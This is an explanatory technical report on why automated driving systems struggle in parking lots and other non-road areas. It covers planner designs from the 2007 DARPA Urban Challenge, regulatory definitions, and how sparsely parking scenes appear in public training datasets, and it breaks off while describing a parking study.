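# Why driving AI fails in parking lots, driveways and other areas off the road

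## How a driving system decides where it may drive

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a supervising driver, within stated limits. Robotaxis run on such systems. Many private cars instead have driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises and stays responsible. Developers have built both mainly for streets, yet most car trips begin and end in a garage, on a driveway or in a parking lot. A non-road area is anywhere that cars drive outside ordinary street lanes, including these places, residential entrances and service alleys. Driving systems have hit gates, chains, poles and parked cars in non-road areas, usually at low speed.

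On a short trip from a home garage to a supermarket, a car first backs out with a few inches to spare beside each mirror and crosses a driveway that has no lane lines. On the street, paint marks the lanes and kerbs mark the edges. Traffic on each side flows one way, signals and signs determine who goes first, and a digital map probably records all of this. In the supermarket parking lot, the lane lines end, there are no signals, and planted islands, concrete wheel stops and open asphalt replace the kerb. Traffic in the aisle between two rows of parked cars may come from either end, whatever the worn arrows indicate, and some drivers cut diagonally across empty spaces. At the end of the aisle, people creep forward and make eye contact to work out who goes first. Shoppers walk down the middle because there is nowhere else to walk. The car must then fit into a space not much wider than itself.

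Stopping is easier in a parking lot because cars move slowly there. A car braking at 5 metres per second squared needs about 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but less than one metre from 10 km/h. A system that is uncertain in a parking lot can nearly always stop, so its collisions there need explaining.

### From sensors to a path

The usual design splits the work into perception, prediction and planning. In perception, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) take measurements many times a second, and neural networks turn these into a description of the scene. This description includes the class, position, size and speed of each object, and the ground between objects. Prediction estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. Planning compares possible paths for the car. It discards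 those that leave the area where the car may drive or pass too close to something, scores the rest for risk, progress and comfort, and sends the best one to the steering, motor and brakes. The cycle then repeats with new measurements.

Lanes help at every stage. A car waiting in a left-turn lane will almost certainly turn left, so the prediction software has very few paths to consider. The same car in a parking aisle could take any path it can physically follow. Signalling also matters more in parking lots, where human drivers often use signals to work out who goes first. ISO and SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the field's standard vocabulary, divides driving into six subtasks: steering, speed control, monitoring, response, manoeuvre planning, and making the vehicle conspicuous with lights, horn and gestures.

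Many systems also carry a prior map, a detailed survey of the area that the operator made before the trip. The car finds its position by matching sensor readings to the map, which also shows things the sensors may not detect in time, such as where the lanes run behind a parked lorry, which signal governs which lane, and where a one-way street begins. But the area can change after the survey. In *Is it Safe to Drive?* (2018), a review of what makes a scene hard for an automated car, Guo, Kurup and Shah noted that obstacles such as fallen trees can alter a scene enough to disrupt this matching, and therefore the car's planning. Private land may have no map at all, or one that went out of date when somebody moved a barrier. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects, sent the robotaxi company Waymo a letter in 2024, *Information Request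 ID PE24016-2*, asking how it chooses which private properties to map and how it limits the effect of traffic control devices that someone has moved since the mapping.

A driving system uses its map, its sensors or both to identify the drivable surface, the ground where it treats driving as allowed. An older and still useful way to represent this surface is a grid laid over the ground, with each cell marked drivable or not. Guo and colleagues list several planners that used such grids, and they treat whether the car could drive over a particular object without damage as a separate question. Height alone is not enough to tell, because a plastic bag may be about as tall as a wheel stop, which could damage the car.

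A grid of the ground cannot represent a barrier arm at windscreen height, but an occupancy network can. This neural network divides the space around the car into small volumes and estimates the probability that each one is occupied. It does not need to identify the object, so it can register a shopping trolley lying on its side, which may not have appeared in an object detector's training data.

The planner's check on a path can then take a simple form. Let D be the drivable surface, W(t) the spots where the wheels touch the ground at time t, and B(t) the volume that the car's body takes up at that time. A path passes if, at every t,

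W(t) lies inside D, and no cell in B(t) has an occupancy probability above a threshold θ.

Much of the trouble in non-road areas comes from the two terms D and θ. If engineers set θ low, the car stops for exhaust fumes and wet leaves, but if they set θ high, the car may drive through a real object that its sensors detect only faintly. Suppose the cells are 40 centimetres high. A chain two centimetres thick, hanging across a parking entrance, fills a twentieth of the height of each cell it crosses. Whether the network marks those cells as full depends on how many sensor readings the chain returned and how the training labels treated nearly empty cells.

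Occupancy shows whether space is free, but not whether a car is allowed there. For example, the level walkway in front of a supermarket's doors is off limits to cars even when it is smooth and empty. On a street, the kerb and the map usually keep a car off such ground, but in a parking lot the boundary may be a change in paving colour.

An end-to-end model replaces the separate stages with one network that takes in sensor data and outputs a path, or steering and speed directly. It learns from recordings of human driving. Guo and colleagues describe an early version in which researchers trained a network to predict steering angle and speed, compared its output with what the human driver had done, and labelled scenes with a poor match as hazardous. They then trained a second network to recognise such scenes in advance. A pure end-to-end model may contain no explicit D. It learns where the car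 may go from where people drove in the recordings, so the choice of recordings matters even more than in a modular system. Many designs now fall between the two, with one jointly trained network that also outputs objects or occupancy as intermediate results, partly so that engineers can find out what went wrong.

### Errors of perception, prediction and planning

A perception error occurs when the system misses an object or surface, or gives it the wrong class or properties. For example, when a chain closes off a parking lot aisle at night, the system may register the aisle as open space and drive the car into the chain.

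In a prediction error, the system correctly identifies another road user but wrongly predicts how it will move. For example, it might detect a parked car with its reversing lights on, predict that the car will stay parked, and pull up behind it just as it backs out.

A planning error occurs when the system has adequate information but chooses a bad path or action. For example, it might locate a concrete pillar to within a few centimetres and still choose a turn so tight that the rear door scrapes it.

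With an end-to-end model, these labels describe the car's behaviour rather than a faulty component, since the model may have no separate planner. They also don't explain why the error happened. A perception error such as the missed chain could come from too little training data, a low-resolution camera or a map that listed the aisle as open. Crash reports often give enough detail to make a reasonable guess at the kind of error, but much less evidence of its cause.

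### Levels and the operational design domain

How much a failure counts against a system depends on what its maker designed it to do. ISO and SAE sort driving automation into six levels by the role left to the human:

- Level 0 is no sustained automation. Emergency braking and lane-keeping nudges belong here, because they step in only for a moment.
- At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 both. The driver supervises throughout and does the rest.
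- At Level 3 the system does the whole driving task under set conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request, with at least several seconds' notice.
- At Level 4 the system also deals with its own failures. It must be able to reach what the standard calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop, with no human help.
- Level 5 is Level 4 without limits on where or when.

The levels describe how driving is divided between the person and the system, not how skilled the system is. ISO and SAE give a parallel-parking feature as an example of Level 2, since a driver supervises it. One of their examples of Level 4 is a car that finds a space by itself in a designated facility while its owner shops. The two cars might make the same manoeuvre in the same lot. A level applies to the feature in use at that moment rather than to the vehicle. It depends on the feature's design, so a driver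 who ignores the road while using Level 2 assistance is still the driver.

A driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions and places in which it is designed to work. NHTSA's letter to Waymo includes in this limits on geography, weather and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular road features. Parking lots illustrate a distinction in ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), standard 34503, between the ODD, which is a specification of the system, and the target operational domain, which is the real environment where it is deployed. That environment may include conditions outside the ODD. ISO accepts that in practice no ODD will cover everything in the target domain, so it calls for an objective boundary between the two and for fallback manoeuvres when the car crosses it.

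A robotaxi whose operational design domain (ODD) is "the streets of this city" will sooner or later carry a passenger who wants to get out at the supermarket door. If the operator has excluded parking lots from the ODD, the car should not enter, and a collision inside points first to a failure to stay within the ODD. If parking lots are included, the system has failed at a task it was supposed to handle. As a fallback, ISO and SAE allow a car to reach a minimal risk condition by stopping in its current path, but in a parking aisle this may block everyone behind it.

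### Whether a parking lot is a road

Official texts disagree on this, and some have changed their answer.

SAE International, the engineering association that defined the levels of driving automation, limits its definitions to "on-road" driving. When it first issued them in 2014, "on-road" meant public roadways, with no mention of parking, according to In Compliance's *SAE Publishes New J3016 Information Report*. In SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), the term also covers parking areas, such as supermarket lots, and private campuses that admit the public. The 2021 edition keeps that wording, as does the joint ISO version, which ISO has since marked for revision.

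The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) publishes the US national standard for signs and markings, the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD). According to a proposal for changes to the manual by the National Committee on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (2016), FHWA extended it in December 2006 to privately owned roads open to the public, including roads within shopping centres and parking lots, but the 2009 edition removed parking areas. An undated FHWA question-and-answer page still counts shopping centre parking lots as places of public travel, which contradicts the current rule.

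That rule is in FHWA's *Part 1 General* (2023), the opening part of the manual's 11th edition. The manual applies to "site roadways open to public travel", such as the roads that run through a shopping centre or a university. It does not apply to parking areas, "including the driving aisles within those parking areas". A first revision took effect on 5 March 2026, according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2026), but it did not change this. FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition, Revision 1 Supplemental Summary of Changes* lists only one edit to the definition of site roadways, a capital letter changed to lowercase.

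| Place on the trip | "On-road" for SAE? | Does the US manual apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Home garage and driveway | No, if closed to the public | No, if closed to the public |
| Service alley | Yes, if open to the public | Yes, if open to the public; an alley counts as a street |
| City street | Yes | Yes |
| Road through a shopping centre | Yes | Yes, as a site roadway |
| Aisle in the supermarket lot | Yes | No |

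The first row is an inference from the wording, since neither body rules on home garages by name.

FHWA lists driving automation systems among the road users that traffic control devices are meant for. Its manual aims to make signs uniform, so that the same shape and colour mean the same thing everywhere. But the federal standard does not apply inside parking areas, where an owner can put up a small stop sign in the store's colours or paint arrows that contradict each other, unless state or local law provides otherwise. FHWA cites a model code that would hold private signs to the state standard, but it applies only in states that adopt it. The National Committee listed other ways in which privately run sites can differ from streets, including many pedestrians, no posted speed limit and no police enforcement of the signs. It also said that most people do not notice when they pass from a public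 street to a private one. Driving software has the same difficulty unless its map marks the boundary.

In its letter to Waymo, NHTSA defined traffic control devices more broadly than the manual does. For that investigation, it included gates and chains that control traffic on private property the cars can reach, so a car that hits one has also disobeyed a traffic control device.

ISO 34503 gives developers a list of attributes for describing an ODD, without separating road from non-road. The scenery attributes cover zones, junctions, fixed and temporary structures, and the drivable area, including its type, geometry, lane specification, signs, edge and surface. Other attributes cover weather, lighting, connectivity and other traffic. The developer states what is included, what is excluded and what is allowed only under certain conditions. This seems the most useful of the three approaches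 for judging a failure, because it replaces the question of whether a lot is a road with questions that can be answered, such as whether the system needs lane markings and what kinds of edge it can handle. The approach works only if companies publish their answers.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis to test is that these failures happen because developers train driving systems mainly on road scenes. This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those it encounters in use. For example, a network trained on millions of kerbs and very few chains should do worse with chains.

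It is a plausible idea, and the early literature already leaned towards it. Guo and colleagues judged in 2018 that automated cars coped with highways but were far from reliable in "cluttered, unstructured or unseen environments". That phrase runs two explanations together, though. "Unseen" is about the training data. "Cluttered" and "unstructured" are about the place, and a place can be hard however much data a developer has collected there. The rival explanations mostly start from this second thought:

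- The geometry may be hard in itself. Getting into a tight space can take several changes of direction, with the front corners swinging wide, and a planner with a perfect description of the scene could still get it wrong. Planners for open space are a research subject of their own.
- Some obstacles are thin or hang in the air. Guo and colleagues singled out cables and tree branches as a detection problem that called for special methods. A cable across a city street would be just as hard to detect; there are simply fewer of them.
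- Sensors have blind spots close to the car. If the bodywork hides a low bollard from every sensor, no amount of training brings the measurement back, although software that remembers the bollard from two seconds earlier can make up for it.
- Map data may be missing or stale, for the reasons that NHTSA raised with Waymo.
- Supervision may fail. With Level 2 assistance a person is supposed to stop the car in time, and that person may have a poor view or react too late.

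These explanations overlap. Chains are thin and probably also rare in training data, so either could equally well explain why a system misses one. The clean way to separate the two would be to retrain the same system with many more parking scenes, leave the sensors, map and planner unchanged, and compare the number of collisions before and after. Companies may well run such tests, but they seldom publish them, and official files seldom include details of the training data.

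The files do often describe the repair. A corrected map suggests that the map was at fault, and new training data would support the hypothesis. Both are weak evidence, because engineers choose whichever repair is quickest, and a map entry that steers cars around one pole will work whether or not the network learns to recognise poles.

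## Parking zones in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge

Parking lots were a problem for driving software before developers trained planners on recordings of streets. DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, held the Urban Challenge on 3 November 2007 at a former air force base in Victorville, California. Eleven driverless cars started the course through a mock town, sharing the streets with one another and with professional drivers. Six finished the course of about 85 km. The rules required cars to park in a lot, so every team had to design for it. The leading teams' planners used hand-written rules and search procedures, so a shortage of parking scenes in training data cannot explain their problems.

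DARPA gave each team a digital street map called the route network definition file. For roads, the file listed lanes as series of GPS waypoints, along with stop lines and intersections. It represented a parking area as a "zone", with a boundary and some marked parking spots but no lanes. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) describes how Boss, Carnegie Mellon's winning car, handled both roads and zones.

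### Following a lane

On a road, Boss's planner worked in a short loop:

1. It drew a curve down the centre of the lane.
2. It placed several target points a fixed distance ahead, one on the centreline and others to the left and right of it.
3. For each target it computed two paths that the car could physically drive, one continuing smoothly from the current steering angle and one starting with a sharper turn.
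4. It scored each path for closeness to obstacles, distance from the centreline and smoothness, and the car began to drive the best one.

This search is very small because the lane already determines where the car is going and which way it should face, so the planner only has to choose how far to move sideways. A zone has no lane for step 1 to use, so step 2 has no basis for placing the targets, and the score in step 4 loses one of its main terms. The destination may be a parking spot 100 metres away that the car must enter at a right angle, with a row of parked cars in between.

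Other vehicles' movements were also harder to predict in zones. On roads, Boss's software assumed that other vehicles would keep to their lanes, and it considered several possibilities wherever a driver had a choice. In zones, it could only extrapolate each vehicle's current motion.

Stanford's car Junior, which came second, had a similar road planner. It generated paths parallel to the lane centre and picked the one that scored best. The team's paper, *Junior* (Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues, 2008), states that this planner could not navigate parking lots.

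### Steering limits and reverse moves

To plan without lanes, software has to reason about what the car can do. The simplest useful description of the car has three numbers: its position x and y, measured at the middle of the rear axle, and its heading θ. If the car travels at speed v with wheelbase L and steering angle δ, then

dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = (v / L) tan δ.

The car cannot move sideways, and it can change its heading only while rolling. At a constant steering angle δ, its rear axle follows a circle of radius R = L / tan δ, where L is the wheelbase. For a wheelbase of 2.9 m and a steering limit of 35 degrees, the smallest radius is 2.9 / 0.70, or about 4.1 m.

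Suppose this car has to turn round in a parking aisle 7 m wide. A half circle would move its rear axle 8.3 m sideways, which is already more than the width of the aisle. If the car is 1.8 m wide and its front bumper is 0.9 m ahead of the front axle, its outer front corner follows a circle of radius 6.3 m, and the whole turn takes up more than 11 m with the bodywork included. The car must therefore reverse at least once. With parked cars on both sides and some margin for error, it may need to reverse twice.

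A planner has to consider reversing, even though this may briefly take the car away from its goal. A planner that looks only for the shortest line to the goal will miss such maneuvers.

### Searching with hybrid A*

Junior's second planner used hybrid A*. Ordinary A* divides space into cells and explores outward from the start, always expanding the cell with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. Because it moves between the centres of cells, it produces kinked paths that a car cannot follow.

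In *Practical Search Techniques in Path Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Dolgov, Thrun and colleagues kept the cells but stored in each one the exact state the car would reach. If the car from the example above starts at x = 10.20 m and y = 4.10 m with a heading of 0 degrees, one metre forward at full left lock takes it to x = 11.19 m and y = 4.22 m with a heading of 13.8 degrees. Ordinary A* would round this state to the middle of a cell. Their method, Hybrid A*, starts the next move from the exact values, so the car can drive each section of the path.

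Junior's search covered an area 160 m square, divided into cells half a metre wide and 5 degrees of heading. That made about 7.4 million cells, too many to search without guidance several times a second. The team guided the search with two estimates of how far the car still had to drive. The first accounted for the car's steering limit but not for obstacles, and it kept the search away from paths that would reach the parking spot facing the wrong way. The second accounted only for obstacles, which exposed dead ends. In a simple test scene, the search explored 21,515 states using straight-line distance and 1,465 using the first estimate. In a scene with dead ends, it explored 68,730 states using the first estimate alone and 10,588 using both.

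The costs determined how the car drove. Reversing cost a little extra, as did each change between forward and reverse. There was also a penalty for driving near obstacles, which needs some care in a parking lot, where almost every useful path is near something. A simple penalty can make a narrow gap look as bad as a wall. When smoothing the path, Dolgov and colleagues used

ρ = [α / (α + d)] × [m / (d + m)] × [(d − D)² / D²],

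where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle, m is the distance to the line midway between obstacles, D is the range beyond which the penalty is zero, and α controls how fast it falls off. On the midway line m is zero, and so is the penalty, however narrow the gap.

To run faster, Hybrid A* keeps only one exact state per cell, so it may discard the state that would have led to the best path, or to any path at all. Larger cells make this more likely. A full planning cycle took 50 to 300 milliseconds, which left time to replan whenever the sensors detected another obstacle.

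Boss instead used a lattice planner, which joined together short, precomputed manoeuvres and searched backward from the parking spot. New obstacles usually appear near the car, where this search ended, so the planner had less to recompute. In a qualifying run, Boss detected more of a parked car as it approached its spot, found its path blocked, and looped round to enter cleanly. *Navigating car-like Robots in unstructured Environments using an Obstacle sensitive Cost Function* describes the graph search used on another car, AnnieWAY. The search's cost estimate also combined the car's steering limits with the shape of the free space.

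### Growing a random tree

MIT's car Talos finished fourth with a single planner for lanes, parking, three-point turns and fields of obstacles. The planner used a rapidly exploring random tree, a method that builds a tree of possible paths. According to Leonard, How and colleagues in *A Perception-Driven Autonomous Urban Vehicle*, it picked a random point, chose a place on the existing tree to start from, and simulated the car and its steering controller driving toward the point. If the simulated path stayed on drivable ground, the planner added it to the tree and tried to connect it to the goal. It repeated these steps until time ran out and sent the best path to the controller, ten times a second. Every branch had to end with the car at a standstill, so that the car always had a safe way to stop.

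Uniformly random points would waste most of this effort in a tight space, so MIT concentrated the points where they were likely to help. For a three-point turn, MIT placed one cloud of points ahead and to the left of the car, the next behind it, and the last ahead again for the final leg. The settings differed between lanes, intersections and parking lots, so Talos's single planner still depended on information about what kind of place the car was in.

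### The cost of one planner or two

Using separate planners for streets and parking lots allows each to be tailored to its surroundings. Boss could compare a few paths on a street and run a more computationally demanding search only in the lot. The drawback is that there is twice as much planning software to test, plus a handover between the two planners. Boss began planning its path through the lot while still approaching the entrance, so it did not have to stop there to plan. Junior used a state machine, a set of driving modes with rules for switching between them, and had separate modes for parking lots and ordinary forward driving.

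The handover depends on an accurate map and an accurate estimate of the car's position. In the race, Junior commonly had to correct its GPS-based position by a metre or more to line up with the map. If a car switches to its zone planner too late, its road planner looks for a lane that isn't there. If it switches on a street by mistake, the zone planner may treat the oncoming lane as open ground.

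Both teams also used their zone planners when a car got stuck on a road, since a search that can get out of a parking spot can also get round a blocked intersection. But the teams had to decide when the car should stop following the lane. Junior's recovery modes ignored certain traffic rules, so entering them too early could be dangerous, while waiting too long would hold up traffic. During the race, Boss stopped behind a car at a stop line and failed to follow when that car moved off. Urmson and colleagues traced this to the zone planner, which had not updated its list of moving obstacles and kept rejecting the way ahead as blocked. Boss eventually turned round and drove an extra 2.7 km.

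MIT used the same motion planner for road and open-space driving, so its developers had only one planner to maintain and avoided a handover between planners. But they had to tune the random sampling for each kind of place, and a poor choice of points could make a simple manoeuvre slow. They also had to decide when the car, Talos, should abandon its lane. Talos ran a timer whenever it made no progress. After 80 seconds the software let it cross zone boundaries anywhere, and after another 80 it dropped the lane limits altogether and treated the area as an obstacle field. Talos therefore still switched from road driving to open-space driving, even though the planner stayed the same.

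### What went wrong in the zones

Talos got stuck at the edge of a parking zone in two of its three missions. The route file listed the neighbouring lane as 12 feet wide, but the real road was more than 30 feet wide and extended into the mapped zone. When the lane detector found the real edges of the road, the car's estimate of its lane shifted, and the zone boundary then ran across it. The software treated this boundary as a barrier, although the ground was clear. The first time, Talos got free only when the timer relaxed the boundary rule.

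In qualifying, Talos had spent more than a minute on its first parking attempt because of a planning error. MIT had misread how DARPA laid out the spot and placed the goal beyond the checkpoint to make sure the car drove over the checkpoint. This put the goal underneath a parked car, so most of the random paths ended in a collision and the planner discarded them. MIT changed the sampling before the final.

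A more serious failure came near a zone exit, where Talos collided with Caroline, the car of the German team CarOLO. MIT had designed its software to class objects by speed rather than recognise vehicles, so it treated anything slow or stationary as a fixed obstacle and anything faster as traffic. Caroline was moving slowly enough to count as fixed, so Talos kept planning a way round it as Caroline kept advancing. Talos braked hard but too late. Leonard and colleagues attributed this collision, and another with Cornell's car at an intersection, to a failure to anticipate what a stopped or slow robot might do. Such prediction errors are a particular problem in parking lots, where slow cars are often about to manoeuvre. Urmson and colleagues counted only one collision between vehicles in the whole race, so they must have left out one of MIT's two.

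Oshkosh's truck TerraMax came closest to a bad crash. According to DARPA, it "went awry in a parking lot", and officials stopped it moments before it would have entered the old commissary building. DARPA gave no cause, so the error could have been in perception, planning or control. The University of Central Florida's car left the road and ended its race in a carport.

Junior did much better. Dolgov and colleagues called its parking and U-turns flawless, though they were judging their own car, and the race was an easy test of parking. Montemerlo and colleagues noted that planning ran faster than usual because the lots had so few obstacles. A supermarket lot on a Saturday afternoon would have been much harder for the planner, and especially for the prediction software.

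### Road and parking modes in learned systems

Learned planners now do much of this work. In an end-to-end design, engineers don't write a scoring term for the centreline or a list of reverse moves. One network can in principle handle both lanes and parking lots without a coded handover between them, as MIT's planning tree did.

It is harder to tell whether the split has gone by 2025 and 2026. Researchers still train some policies for parking alone, and some consumer cars now drive from one parking space to another without the driver having to change modes. Such a car may still switch to a separate parking network when it reaches the lot, and developers seldom publish enough of their designs to rule this out. Even a single network can behave like two if its training recordings contain few parking aisles, and engineers then have no switch in the code to inspect.

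## What road datasets contain and how parking models transfer

Outsiders can inspect the public datasets that researchers use to train and compare driving models, but not companies' private training data. A company with its own fleet can record whole trips, pick out the parking scenes and train on them as often as it likes. The public datasets show only which places and surfaces researchers have recorded, labelled and scored models on.

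### The "parking" class in Cityscapes

Cityscapes is a collection of street photographs from 50 cities, mostly in Germany, in which annotators gave almost every pixel a class such as road, car or building. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts et al., 2016) presents 5,000 finely labelled images and 20,000 rougher ones. The 30 classes include parking, which the Cityscapes *dataset overview* groups with road, sidewalk and rail track as flat ground. But parking is not among the 19 classes scored in the benchmark, which leaves out those that Cordts and colleagues considered too rare.

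Their definition of parking is also narrow. A surface counts as parking only if a change of height or material separates it from the road, and painted lines are not enough. In a typical supermarket lot, the aisle and the spaces share the same asphalt, so annotators following this rule would label both as road. A network trained on these labels could learn that the lot is drivable, but not where the aisle ends and the spaces begin.

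Where the parking label does apply, training code normally ignores it. Label files in the Cityscapes format give each class a training number, with 255 marking classes to ignore. One such file from the University of Zurich assigns 255 to parking and also excludes it from evaluation. A network trained on only the 19 scored classes must still assign one of them to a brick-paved parking bay. Whether it picks road, sidewalk or grass affects neither its training nor its score.

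The benchmark leaves out other things that are common in parking lots. Its score excludes the "ground" class, which annotators used for areas that cars and pedestrians share, and the "dynamic" class, which they used for movable objects such as bins, luggage, chairs and presumably shopping trolleys. It also excludes guard rails, but it includes single poles, walls and fences. Driveways have no class of their own.

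A control experiment in the same paper shows how regular street photographs are. For each pixel position, Cordts and colleagues found the commonest label in the training images. They then submitted this one fixed picture as the answer for every test image. Their measure was intersection over union,

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of pixels the prediction correctly gave to a class, FP the number it wrongly gave to that class, and FN the number it missed. The fixed picture averaged only 10.1% over the 19 classes, yet it scored 80.0% for road. A model can therefore do fairly well on road just by learning where in the picture it usually lies. That habit would probably help much less in a parking lot, where cars and planted islands stand at all angles.

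### Half a percent of BDD100K

BDD100K contains 100,000 video clips of 40 seconds each, which drivers recorded on more than 50,000 trips in New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other parts of the United States. According to Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *BDD100K*, annotators labelled the frame at the tenth second of each clip, and the labels include a scene type. The supplement to the conference version, *BDD100K* (2020), gives the counts:

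| Scene type | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| City street | 61,960 | 62.3% |
| Highway | 24,987 | 25.1% |
| Residential | 11,753 | 11.8% |
| Parking lot | 536 | 0.54% |
| Tunnel | 206 | 0.21% |
| Gas station | 40 | 0.04% |

BDD100K's share of parking scenes looks low even for ordinary driving. If a driver spends one minute of a 20-minute trip in parking lots, an even sample of the trip would contain 5% parking scenes, about nine times that share. The choice of clips may explain the difference. The dataset has no scene type for driveways, so any it contains are probably labeled "residential".

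*The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (2019) left out even these few images when it used BDD100K to train a scene classifier. It kept only the residential, highway and city street images, which is reasonable for collecting traffic signs. *Enhanced free space detection in multiple lanes based on single CNN* (2019) describes a network that finds drivable ground and identifies the type of street. It merged BDD100K's parking lots with gas stations, tunnels and undefined scenes into a single class called "others". BDD100K's pixel labels follow a similar pattern to those of Cityscapes. In the label lists of Vis4D, a computer vision library, "parking" and "garage" appear in BDD100K's longer set of classes but not in its 19-class set.

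A network adjusts its weights after each batch of training images, and when few of the images show parking lots, many batches contain none. If 0.5% of the images show parking lots, the chance that a random batch of 64 has none is 0.995⁶⁴, or about 73%, so nearly three in four adjustments are based entirely on other scenes.

One pass through 70,000 training images would include 350 parking scenes. Engineers can raise the proportion by drawing those images more often. But at six per batch, each one would appear about 19 times per pass, and the network might memorise those lots instead of learning what parking lots have in common.

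The overall score can also hide the problem. Suppose that a model is 95% accurate on roads and 60% accurate in parking lots. With the same 0.5% share, its overall accuracy is

0.995 × 95% + 0.005 × 60% = 94.8%.

Raising its accuracy in parking lots to 95% would add less than 0.2 percentage points to this figure. Raising its accuracy on roads by 0.2 points would add slightly more, so a team that chose between models by overall accuracy would prefer the road improvement. A separate score for parking lots would reveal the weakness, but only roughly, because a validation set of 10,000 images would include about 50 parking scenes. With so few, a measured accuracy of 60% could easily be off by 14 points in either direction.

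### Car parks on maps and parking datasets

The nuScenes dataset has fewer recordings but adds detailed maps. *nuScenes Revisited* (2025) describes 1,000 selected scenes, recorded by expert drivers in two cities. The nuScenes maps cover Boston and Singapore, and code on Hugging Face for reading them lists car-park areas as a class alongside drivable area, pedestrian crossings and walkways. The documentation of the driving library Tactics2D shows map layers for car parks and "generic drivable areas" in nuPlan, a dataset for testing planners.

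A planner that uses these maps can locate a car park, but the outline on the map does not mean that the recording car ever drove into it. A car passing on the street records the entrance from outside and perhaps the first row of parked cars.

*ParkingScenes* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 datasets by whether they cover parking. It lists KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo Open, BDD100K and Cityscapes as having no parking environment. That is too strong for BDD100K, which has 536 parking images. The paper also reports no parking manoeuvres in any of the five, which matters more for a planner. KITTI, BDD100K and Cityscapes also lack views all round the car, so a network trained on them gets no images of what is behind a reversing car.

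Other datasets were built specifically for parking. PSV, DeepPS and SNU Parking contain views all round the car, with the parking spaces marked. They suit parking-space detection networks, which estimate where each space is from such images. This gives the planner a goal, but a network that detects only the corners of painted spaces will miss a chain across the entrance. These three datasets also lack the car's motion and controls, so a network cannot learn from them how to drive into the space. DLP contains vehicle paths from drone video, which are useful for prediction, but it has no views from the car.

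The newest datasets, released with *ParkFormer* in 2025 and *ParkingScenes* in 2026, combine camera views with complete manoeuvres and the control inputs that produced them. But both come entirely from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

### What a parking policy has to know

A policy, in this field, is the part of the software that turns what the car knows into an action. Fu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ParkFormer*, trained a parking policy end to end. At each moment it takes in:

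- images from cameras around the car
- the centre and direction of the chosen parking space
- the car's own speed and acceleration
- the positions, speeds and accelerations of pedestrians nearby

The network converts the images into a view from above that covers a square 20 m wide, divided into 10 cm cells. It uses the position of the chosen space to pick out the relevant part of this view, forecasts the pedestrians' movements over the next ten time steps, and then outputs acceleration, steering and gear. A parking car has to finish within centimetres of a particular spot, unlike a car following a lane.

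Fu and colleagues trained and tested their network in two simulated places, one with 64 perpendicular spaces and one with six parallel spaces along a street. They collected 272 parking episodes, about 46,400 frames. They kept only those in which the car finished within half a metre and half a degree of its target, so the network had no failed attempts to learn from.

The policy parked successfully in 96.57% of attempts in the perpendicular spaces and collided in 1.16%. In the parallel spaces, it succeeded in 97.30% and collided in 1.40%. Fu and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the network to measure each part's contribution. Without the pedestrian forecaster, success in the perpendicular spaces fell to 78.36% and collisions rose to 20.54%. With a simpler method of telling the network which space to park in, success was 90.35%, but the car's average distance from the centre of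 the space grew from 21 cm to 92 cm.

The jump in collisions recalls the Urban Challenge, where a prediction error led to the MIT car's collision near a zone exit. However, the test was easier than parking in a real lot in several ways. The policy received pedestrians' positions as numbers, apparently from the simulator, whereas a real car would have to detect them. Each attempt began within 7 m of the space, so the policy never had to drive the length of an aisle. It was also tested in the same two places where it had trained.

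### Better demonstrations for the same network

The *ParkingScenes* experiment is more useful for judging the effect of training because it kept the network fixed and changed only the data. Chen and colleagues reused the design of E2E Parking, an earlier network trained on about 22,000 frames from four human drivers in CARLA. They replaced the human driving with paths from Hybrid A*, the search method that Stanford's Junior used in 2007. A controller followed each path by repeatedly calculating the best steering and throttle for the next short stretch.

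The full dataset has 22 parking spaces. The simulated car parked in each one 16 times with pedestrians present and 16 times without, for a total of 704 episodes and about 105,000 frames. For this experiment, Chen and colleagues used only the pedestrian-free episodes from the 16 reverse-in spaces, at most 256 episodes.

| Result | Human driving | Computed paths |
|---|---|---|
| Parked in the right space | 91.41% | 96.35% |
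| Collided | 2.08% | 1.04% |
| Average distance from the centre of the space | 0.30 m | 0.24 m |
| Average error in direction | 0.87° | 0.61° |

Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the smoother, more consistent paths. Human drivers wobble and correct themselves late, and a network that copies them learns these habits too. That seems plausible, but some of the improvement could have come from having more data, since the computed set may also have been larger. If the 256 episodes were of average length, they contained about 38,000 frames.

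The comparison is also less controlled than it looks, because the human driving figures come from the E2E Parking paper and were not measured again alongside the others. The test used 16 spaces with eight attempts at each, or 128 attempts in total, so a difference of five percentage points is about six successful parks.

Still, the same kind of network did better when trained on different parking data, so its limits in a parking lot came at least partly from its training. The experiment was narrow, with the same daylight in every episode and no pedestrians. The result also doesn't show how a network trained on roads would have done in those 16 spaces.

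### Dino-Diffusion Parking and changes in weather

A change in weather alone can disrupt a parking policy. In *Dino-Diffusion Modular Designs Bridge the Cross-Domain Gap in Autonomous Parking*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a system on 800 expert manoeuvres in the CARLA simulator, in dry weather with the sun 75 degrees above the horizon. They then tested it without retraining in the same conditions and in two others. The mild change lowered the sun to 25 degrees and added some rain and wet ground. The large change lowered it to 5 degrees, with heavier rain and slightly more fog.

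The test lot had 16 spaces on each side, and the car started from six positions for each space. The map was the same in all three kinds of weather. The experiment therefore tests how well a parking policy works when the lot looks different. It does not test whether a driving policy transfers from roads to parking lots.

The system has three modules, for perception, planning and control.
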